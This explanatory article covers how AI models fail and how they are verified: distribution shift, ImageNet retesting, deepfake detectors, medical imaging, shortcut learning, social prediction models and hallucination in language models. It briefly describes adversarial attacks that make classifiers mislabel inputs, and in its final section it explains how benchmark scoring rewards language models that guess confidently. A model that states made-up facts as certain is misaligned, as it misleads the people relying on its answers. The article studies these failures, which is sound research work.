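# Which AI models are most prone to failure, and how they can be verified before release

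## What counts as a failure of an AI model, and what does verifying one mean?

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A simple example is an image classifier, which attaches a label such as "stop sign" to a photograph. Language models, which produce text in answer to text, are much larger. To build a classifier, developers collect photographs with their correct labels and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the correct ones. They keep some of the photographs out of training, so the model's accuracy on these held-out photographs (the share it labels correctly) is a fair estimate of how well it will do on new photographs of the same kind.

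A held-out score reliably predicts a model's performance only on cases of the same kind as the held-out ones. Held-out photographs normally come from the same collection as the training photographs, with the same cameras, streets and weather. A statistician would call both sets samples from one distribution, P, which describes which inputs occur, how often, and with which right answers. The held-out score estimates the probability that the model is right on a case from P. If the model is used on cases from a different distribution, Q, the score doesn't establish how often it will be right on them unless Q resembles P. A sign classifier that relies on the blue sky behind most of its training photographs will score well, because the held-out photographs have the same sky, but it may do badly when the sky is grey.

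This difference between development data and data in use is called distribution shift. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a model trained on daylight scenes is given night ones. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, as when a road authority gives an old sign a new meaning. Fuyuki Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, said in an interview for NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018) that companies first build a trial version on trial data. Some of the engineers' worries, he said, start only after the trial has succeeded, because good results may not carry over to actual data.

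An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Shin Nakajima describes two well-known cases in the same issue of NII Today. In one, researchers added noise to a picture of a panda, and the model labelled it a gibbon, though it still looked like a panda to people. In the other, researchers put black graffiti on a stop sign, and the model took it for a speed limit sign. The researchers computed the panda noise specifically to mislead the model, which is why a model can tolerate a good deal of random noise but still misclassify an image with much fainter noise of this kind.

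### Failures of models and failures of systems

An AI model is almost always part of a system that also includes software, data feeds, tools and people, and the model and the system can fail separately. Yu and colleagues divide the technical part of a system into six layers, from the service that users see down to the hardware, and the model is one of these layers. They count 173 outages of ChatGPT in 2023, which were system failures and don't measure the quality of the model's answers. The way people use a model can also cause failures. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, cite press reports that the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which greatly raised the chance of a false match. Testing that model on clear photographs would have missed the problem.

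Yu and colleagues use a definition from dependable computing, in which a failure occurs when the delivered service departs from the correct service, and a fault is the root cause. This definition works well for outages but less well where nobody has specified what correct service is. Raji and colleagues consider the obvious ways to specify it and find a problem with each. "Fit for its intended use" breaks down when the intended use is impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" lets the vendor choose claims too weak for the job. "Meets the expectations of everyone concerned" is so broad that it includes every ethical complaint about AI. A workable compromise is to count as a failure any output or action outside what the developer specified, or what a user could reasonably expect, for the intended use. People can still disagree about what is reasonable, and no definition in this literature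 eliminates such disputes.

### Verification and validation

Suppose a company wants to sell the sign classifier and knows that its cameras produce grainy pictures in poor light. Robustness means keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change, so a tester cannot check the claim "our model is robust" without knowing which behaviour and which change it covers. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for an explicit robustness claim that states which model or system will keep which behaviour, under which conditions, and by what standard. The standard is the acceptance criterion, the result that the model must reach to pass.

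For the sign classifier, the claim might be that version 1.0 correctly labels at least 90% of a set of test photographs when they contain Gaussian noise of a stated strength. Gaussian noise is random grain. For each pixel, the tester draws a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to the pixel's brightness, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength is σ, say 0.1. If the model labels 960 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly but only 880 of the same photographs with noise, it fails, because the claim concerns noisy photographs and its accuracy on those is 88%, compared with 96% on the clean ones.

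A model that passes a test with one kind of noise passes for that noise only. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another, so blur, fog and lighting each need their own test. Work by Taori and colleagues, which Raji and colleagues cite, supports this warning. It found that image models researchers had tested on artificial alterations were still not robust to natural changes such as different lighting or pose.

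Checking the 90% claim is verification, which tests whether the model meets a stated requirement. Validation tests whether the model does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. Both terms come from ordinary engineering. Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article for systems engineers, that their high-level definitions stay the same when a system contains AI.

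A model can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. Verification takes the requirement as given, so only validation can show that the requirement itself is wrong. The sign classifier could pass with 92% and still be useless to drivers because most of the 8% it gets wrong are stop signs, or because real grain from a cheap sensor comes in streaks instead of following a bell curve. It could also fail with 88% and still work well for drafting a map that a person corrects afterwards.

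### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

To write a program that calculates income tax, a programmer turns the tax law into rules. A tester picks an income, works out the tax by hand and compares it with the program's result. If the figures differ, somebody finds the faulty line and repairs it. Ishikawa, in NII Today, calls this way of building software deductive and contrasts it with machine learning, which is inductive: people supply data, and training produces the rules. Each step of the tester's routine becomes difficult with machine learning.

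AI models have no written specification for each input. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a stop sign, and if anybody could, there would be no need to train a model. Developers can instead specify the required accuracy across a whole set of photographs, such as 90%, but this doesn't determine which photographs the model may get wrong. A single wrong label is therefore not a bug in the conventional software sense, since the model may produce it and still meet its requirement.

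Correct answers are also hard to obtain. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the tax law is one example. For photographs, the oracle is a person who labels each one, which is slow and can introduce errors. A summary of a long report may have dozens of acceptable versions, with no agreed way to rank them. Some models also give different outputs when run repeatedly on the same input. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in the car industry, lists this difficulty under the design of test cases.

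Developers usually correct a model by retraining it with more or different data, which can change its behaviour throughout. Pullum lists this among the challenges, using the engineers' phrase "change anything, change everything". A Japanese research poster by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues (2019), *高信頼な機械学習応用システム* ("Highly reliable machine-learning application systems"), gives an example in which extra training data raises a model's overall accuracy from 78% to 82%, but a breakdown by attributes such as "red car" shows that its weak areas have moved and grown in number. A test result therefore applies to only one version of a model, and a retrained version must be tested again. Finding the cause of an error is just as hard because, as Nakajima points out, a correct algorithm can give strange results when the data is odd, and a faulty algorithm can give results that look right.

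Engineers who build these systems have reported much the same. The main survey is by Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019), *How do engineers perceive difficulties in engineering of machine-learning systems?*. It ran as a web form in June and July 2018 and drew 278 valid answers, according to the poster by Ishikawa and colleagues; 31% of respondents worked in manufacturing and 23% in the software industry. For each phase of development they judged whether existing methods would do or whether the work needed fundamentally new thinking. In Pullum's summary, the properties of machine learning that troubled them most were these:

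- the lack of an oracle
- the impossibility of 100% accuracy
- uncertain behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested
- heavy dependence on the training data

*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the survey's respondents rated requirements engineering the hardest activity, above all making decisions with customers. In a conventional project, the customer agrees to a specification at the start and checks the product against it at the end. Ishikawa and Yoshioka held that this sequence fails for machine learning because of the "impossibility of prior estimation or assurance of achievable accuracy". The company with the sign classifier can put 90% accuracy into a contract, but nobody knows whether the model can achieve it until somebody has trained it.

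The survey records opinions. Its organisers recruited through machine-learning and software-engineering groups, mailing lists and social media in Japan, so it probably over-represents people who already found the subject troublesome. Only 2% of respondents worked in quality assurance, and the survey predates the spread of chatbots. Still, the complaints follow from how training works and do not depend on the country or year. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled similar interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners.

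### How systems have failed in public use

Raji and colleagues looked for evidence that bad products reach the public, since difficulties in development do not prove this. They used a repository of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped to compile. They kept 283 of its more than 800 cases, all dated 2012 to 2021, in which the product was presented as AI, machine learning or "data-driven" and a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm. They then tagged and regrouped these cases until they had a taxonomy with four main categories.

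The first type of failure is attempting an impossible task. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper claiming to infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between a face and a criminal record is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. A better model would not fix this, and an ordinary held-out test might not reveal it, because a model that reproduces biased labels will agree with held-out labels that share the bias. Other tasks are impossible for practical reasons. Raji and colleagues include many predictive policing tools in this group because accurate data on where and when crimes occur do not exist.

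In an engineering failure, the task may have been feasible, but the developers designed, built or safeguarded the system badly. After the BBC exposed cheating in English-language exams for UK visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for others. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results and sought no expert opinion at that stage, but it began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. Raji and colleagues do not know how ETS tuned the model, but they object that the design gave so little weight to the people it falsely accused.

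A system that was developed reasonably well can also fail after release, when conditions change, an attacker interferes, or people use it in ways its designers hadn't planned for. Google's search engine, which used a large language model to process queries, handled negation badly. When someone asked what to do during a seizure, it returned a list of things not to do. Raji and colleagues also include adversarial examples in this category, though they cite the criticism that some researchers who study them pay little attention to what real attackers are likely to do.

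The remaining failures are overstated claims, which the paper calls "communication failures." The startup ScaleFactor raised money on the promise of AI that would replace accountants for small businesses. Former employees said that dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Claims can also mislead when they rest on a badly chosen test. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English translation was as accurate as a human's. Outside researchers found that it no longer matched human translation when judges saw whole documents or compared it with the work of expert translators.

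The 283 cases show ways systems fail but not how often, because journalists report scandals and nobody counted the systems that worked. Other studies have measured failure rates for particular kinds of model. The categories also overlap, and some of the products were simple formulas with little machine learning.

Raji and colleagues use the cases to argue that most discussion of AI risk rests on a "functionality assumption", the unspoken premise that the products work. They cite a review that found that few AI ethics guidelines acknowledged that a product might not work as advertised. Audits of hiring software check that protected groups are selected at no less than 80% of the rate of others, but rarely check whether the software can pick good employees. They think the first question should be whether a product works, because a working product has benefits to weigh against its harms, whereas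 one that does not work should not be on the market, however fair or transparent it is.

Some of this is dated. The authors extend the argument to fears of losing control over very capable AI, which they called extremely premature in early 2022. This is also the weakest step, since a model can be both highly capable and undependable, and worrying about dependability does not rule out worrying about control. They name exceptions on the regulatory side, including the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software and the draft of the EU's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act as passed requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that rules of this kind set expectations without specifying how an auditor should check whether they are met.

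## Which recognition and prediction models fail most?

Recognition models label existing things, such as photographs or X-rays, while prediction models estimate future outcomes, such as whether a student will drop out of school. Detectors of AI-generated images and video have the worst record among the kinds of models that researchers have retested outside their original conditions. Many scored almost perfectly in their developers' own tests but do little better than chance on current material.

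Deciding which recognition and prediction models fail most is a matter of judgement, because published tests don't support a ranking. Each kind of model has its own tasks and measure of success, so a ten-point drop in naming objects is not comparable with a ten-point drop in finding tumours. Researchers also choose which models to retest, and they tend to pick ones they already suspect.

### What incident databases can show

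Databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem. They contain reports of harm but not how often people used each model, which is also missing from the 283 cases that Raji and colleagues studied.

Incident counts depend heavily on who compiles them. The public AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), and its blog reports another 148 added between May and July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The 2025 total averages about 30 a month, whereas the OECD's monitor reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300 (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*). Much of this tenfold difference probably comes from how the two collect incidents. The OECD monitor starts from clusters of news articles supplied by a news intelligence platform, while the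 AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

Both depend mainly on the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a small fraction of reported incidents reach the AI Incident Database, almost all from English-language media, so the database reflects what gets reported more than what happens. A few volunteers can also shape the record. Seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the entries that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined.

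Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents and links more of them to OpenAI than to any company filing with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's models may fail unusually often, or they may just have a great many users and a lot of press coverage. Many entries also describe misuse of a model that worked, such as a November 2026 item in the OECD monitor about criminals who used AI-generated influencers in shopping scams. The monitor's chart shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news, even as the media pay them more attention.

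The databases are better for finding out what can go wrong. One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure is possible, and developers can then test for it. Because so much harm goes unreported, the counts also give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of it. Comparing kinds of model requires experiments that test each model on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

### Image classifiers

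The best-known experiment of this sort used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image classifiers through the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built the test a second time. They went to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, for pictures from a similar period, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels using the original instructions. The new test set had 10,000 photographs.

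Every classifier did worse on the new ImageNet test images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Bad luck in the choice of photographs cannot explain this, since with 10,000 of them chance moves a score by about one point either way. Over-tuning was a more serious suspect. Developers had used the old test for years, and they might have kept whatever changes happened to suit its particular pictures. In that case the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new test closely followed a straight line:

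new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point improvement on the old test corresponded to an improvement of slightly more than one point on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, scores returned almost to their original levels.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the drop to how the dataset was replicated. Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones by the share of workers who accepted each label. With only a few workers per photograph, that share is noisy, so a photograph could get a high share by luck and be harder than it looked. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on average remained unexplained. The experiment is therefore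 weaker evidence that models are fragile than its headline figures suggest, but it is still good evidence that a score depends on small decisions about which pictures to include.

Training on more varied pictures helps a good deal. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions on the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with a conventional classifier that had the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On Recht's new photographs, CLIP scored 70.1% and the conventional model 64.3%. The difference was much larger on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, where CLIP scored 72.3% against 32.6%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) attributed most of CLIP's advantage to the diversity of its training data, which means CLIP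 had probably seen more pictures like the unusual ones than the conventional model had.

Many specialised classifiers, including detectors of AI-generated pictures, now start from a broadly trained model such as CLIP. The detectors show that this isn't always enough.

### Detectors of synthetic media

A deepfake is an image, video or recording generated or altered with AI, often to show a person doing or saying something they didn't. A detector gives each item a score, with higher scores for items more likely to be fake. Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

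Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that was actually in circulation. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. A team of seven traced the items to their sources where possible, labelled them real or fake, and left out those they couldn't settle. They ran published detectors as they stood, then fine-tuned them, which means training them further, on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. Five of the results were as follows:

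| Detector | Medium | AUC in earlier tests | AUC on the new material | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their results table gives about 41% for video. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a model that fell 48% from a perfect score of 1.0 would score 0.52, barely better than chance.

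This was partly because the technology for making fakes had changed. GenConViT and another video detector were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the technique behind many recent generators. Fine-tuning on a collection that included such videos reduced the gap to 5.4%. Even after fine-tuning, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which any forger can add.

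The collection is probably harder than everyday material, since people often submitted items they couldn't judge for themselves. Its results also somewhat overstate the accuracy of commercial audio detectors, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Even so, no commercial product reached 90% accuracy in any medium.

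UFD failed to improve partly because of its settings, so its poor result doesn't show that the whole design is bad. UFD simply adds a small classifier to CLIP, and after fine-tuning it labelled everything fake. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned the same approach more carefully and reached 81% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best commercial image detector.

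A year later, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found similar results for political material. It tested academic, government and commercial detectors on 232 images and 173 videos shared on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The highest AUC for an academic or government detector was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. Accuracy was misleading because most of the items were fake. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a free model, scored 86% on the images by labelling everything fake. Only four commercial tools beat this strategy on images, and none did on video.

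Some products did separate real from fake images well. Reality Defender, a commercial detector, had an AUC of 0.96, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had 0.97. Lin and colleagues suggest that regular updates help paid tools, and that the general models among them also benefit from looking things up online. If a model recognizes a famous fake by finding a fact-checker's article about it, that success may be little evidence of how it would handle a new fake.

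#### Results from 2026

Deepfake detectors do worse on videos from newer generators. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent systems to generate 2,420 videos of people speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real ones. Nine detectors scored between 18 and 45 AUC points lower than on an earlier test, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.70. People recognised just 52.6% of the fakes. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the detectors had learned from an older collection of manipulated faces, while these fakes were entirely synthetic. But someone checking a suspicious clip doesn't know how it was made, so a detector has to work on both kinds.

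Generated videos of crisis events were just as difficult to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), seven detectors had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. With the false-alarm rate held to 5%, they caught at most 7.5% of the fakes on average. The detectors' rankings on public tests also didn't carry over to these videos. This failure is worse than the one on ImageNet, where scores on the old test still showed which models were better. A newsroom choosing a detector from published scores might not even get the best of these weak detectors.

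Detectors can also flag real pictures as fake. How often they do depends on the threshold, the score above which a detector calls a picture fake. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) set each detector's threshold at the point where it made mistakes equally often on the real and fake pictures in a reference set, then counted how many of 9,115 real smartphone photographs it flagged. With older fakes in the reference set, several detectors looked usable, and UnivFD (also called UFD) flagged only 0.2% of the photographs. With current AI images instead, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%, and UnivFD flagged 39.1%.

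Much of this follows from how they set the threshold. No detector's AUC exceeded 0.624 on the current images, and a detector that weak will misclassify close to half of each group when the threshold makes the two error rates equal. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss most of the fakes. With false alarms on the reference set held at 5%, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. Von Stryk and Keuper had suspected that the heavy image processing in new phones confuses detectors. They cannot settle this with their data, because only 212 of the 935,399 photographs in their pool came from phones released in 2021 or later.

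#### Keeping a detector current

Frequent retraining is the obvious remedy. BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, runs a competition in which some participants supply new fakes and others submit detectors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), written by two BitMind employees, reports that successive versions of the company's detector improved from an AUC of 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. The test fakes came from generators that the oldest version had not been trained on. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the product reached 0.822, compared with the 0.79 that Chandra and colleagues had measured for the best commercial rival.

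The vendor reported these results for its own product, and a detector from April 2026 has an advantage on fakes from 2024 because its developers have had two years to see how people made them. The company also reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, its detector caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A platform that checks millions of genuine videos a day could hardly accept a higher false-alarm rate.

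Audio provides the clearest case of a detector staying accurate over time. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a machine detector was 95.5% accurate in 2021 and 94.5% accurate in 2026, although the later test covered 138 ways of producing fake speech instead of 13. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two of the newer families of speech generator. Human listeners' accuracy at recognising real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, apparently because they had become suspicious of all recordings.

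### Medical imaging models

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups hurried to build models that could recognise the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans. Raji and colleagues note that for some time nobody tested whether the new pandemic tools were useful. In *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212. They screened these for relevance and quality, which left 62, and judged that none described a model fit for clinical use.

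Teams assembled their data from overlapping public collections, so the same image could appear in both training and testing. Several took their examples of ordinary pneumonia from a collection of images of children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score well on such data by telling adults from children.

Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers without rerunning the models, so they judged the quality of the evidence, and some of the models may have worked. In a later review, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng found that 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on data from patients elsewhere than on their developers' data. Only 21 lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so most drops were much smaller than those of the deepfake detectors, although the review covered only algorithms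 that had been tested on outside data.

The evidence for AI in breast screening is now much stronger. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which an AI model helped radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, with no significant rise in false alarms and 44% less scan-reading work for radiologists. The result applies to one product in one country's screening programme, with radiologists still making the decisions. Even so, it shows that a medical imaging model can do well outside the laboratory when its task is narrow and the images are consistent.

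### How a model can be right for the wrong reason

The COVID-19 models that could tell adults from children are an example of shortcut learning, a term that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularised in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the development data but does not reliably do so in other data.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia in X-rays. For patients too ill to walk, staff use a portable X-ray machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. Half of the patients in the hospital's records have pneumonia. Diagnosing these patients from the mark alone would be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% from the shadows on the lungs alone.

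Training adjusts a model to make fewer mistakes on its examples, regardless of which cues are medically meaningful, so the model learns to rely on the mark. It scores 95% on the held-out images because they come from the same hospital and carry the same marks. Using the shadows would be more sensible, but a model that did so would score 90% and rank lower.

Now a second hospital, which uses portable machines for everybody, buys the winning model. Again, half of the patients have pneumonia. Every image has the mark, so the model predicts pneumonia every time and is right for only 50% of patients. The losing model would still have scored 90% if the disease looks the same in both hospitals. More images from the first hospital would not have revealed the problem, because they would have had the same marks in the same places.

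Suppose instead that the mark, like the shadows, gives the right answer 90% of the time. Both models then score 90% at the first hospital, and neither the data nor the score gives developers a reason to prefer one. Training starts from random numbers inside the model, and these may determine whether the model learns to use the mark or the shadows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification, meaning that the development process can produce any of several models that score equally well but behave differently in use.

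"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes several models trained to recognise diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test but differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. A team can therefore follow a published training procedure exactly, match the published score, and still have a model that does worse in its own clinic.

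The two problems have slightly different remedies, but both depend on somebody thinking of the right cue. Developers can counter a known shortcut by removing the cue or collecting examples in which it points to the wrong answer, such as healthy patients with the mark. To address underspecification, they need to train several models and choose between them with a further test in which the likely cues point to different answers.

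Shortcuts may also explain some failures of deepfake detectors. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned patterns peculiar to academic datasets, although their experiment did not isolate any. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes how to test for shortcuts by changing one condition at a time. Images from a new generator show whether a detector depends on traces of the old one, and images of new subjects show whether it depends on the content. Average accuracy can hide a failure on one generator. A detector that is 98% accurate on nine familiar generators and 50% accurate on a tenth averages 93%, but its accuracy in use would be much lower if most forgers used the tenth.

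### Predictions about people's lives

Courts, employers and welfare agencies use machine learning to predict what a person will do, then base decisions about that person on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case against this practice in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They identify seven recurring flaws and argue that developers should have to address them before anyone treats such a system as legitimate.

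Some of these flaws would remain even if a model accurately predicted what it was trained to predict. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the data cover arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A school can learn which pupils are likely to fail but not which ones extra teaching would help. Wang and colleagues add that these models are subject to distribution shift, work less well for some groups, leave people little chance to contest a decision, and encourage gaming once people learn which factors count.

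Another objection to prediction models is that the future may not be very predictable. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They gave 160 teams data on several thousand American families, including thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes for the children and their households when the children were fifteen. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes, such as eviction. They were only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs.

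A detector of fake videos can do very well in the laboratory and fail outside it, but the models that predict people's lives from childhood data did poorly in their first fair test, even without distribution shift. Either the data lacked the relevant facts or much of what happens to people can't be predicted from their childhood. Organisations may act on weak predictions anyway, and their mistakes can harm people. Michigan's MIDAS system shows this harm, although it looked for past fraud instead of predicting future conduct. Raji and colleagues describe how it falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

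The strongest counterargument is that people are bad at these predictions too. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied New York City judges deciding whether defendants should await trial in jail. In a simulation, following a model's risk ranking could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. This suggests that a model can be far from perfect and still improve on judges' decisions. The estimate required assumptions because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers addressed this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

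For nearly a decade, Wisconsin used a model to warn schools about pupils who might drop out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the model ranked pupils by risk accurately. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The researchers also argued that the state could direct help to pupils just as efficiently using information about their schools and districts instead of individual risk scores.

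## Which language models, agents and robot controllers fail most?

Language models write whole passages, agents use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and robot controllers turn camera images and instructions into movements. Of the three, robot controllers have the largest measured drops in performance when conditions change. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them. Three completed more than 94% of the standard simulated tasks but fewer than 17% once the camera had moved.

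Even recent agents often fail at a task they completed on an earlier attempt. Language models seldom get well-known facts wrong, but they can invent obscure ones and state them just as confidently. This ordering is only rough, as with the recognition and prediction models.

### Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large free model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute hallucinations to how developers train and score language models.

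A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model can get them right in sentences it has never seen. If a person's birthday is missing from the text, the model can't work it out, because birthdays follow no pattern. But it has learned that a date usually comes after "was born on", so it supplies one. This would happen even if every statement in the training text were true.

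Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can do the sorting too: count a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones when it sorts will also produce false ones when it writes. They prove that

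error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The sorting test uses an even mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might produce. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and how often such statements really occur. Training a model to predict the next word tends to make this difference small.

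For facts without a pattern, a model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because capitals appear in the text many times.

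This bound applies only to a model straight after its first stage of training, and it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers also train models further to be more truthful, which helps. The second part of the argument is about why so many false statements remain after this later training.

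Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one says "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets four right. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so the guesser wins 64 to 60 despite making 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

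*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

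The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who used this method would rank lower in any ranking based on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the test should deduct 3 points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.75. In the example of the two models, the cautious one still gets 60 points, while the guesser gets 64 − 108 = −44.

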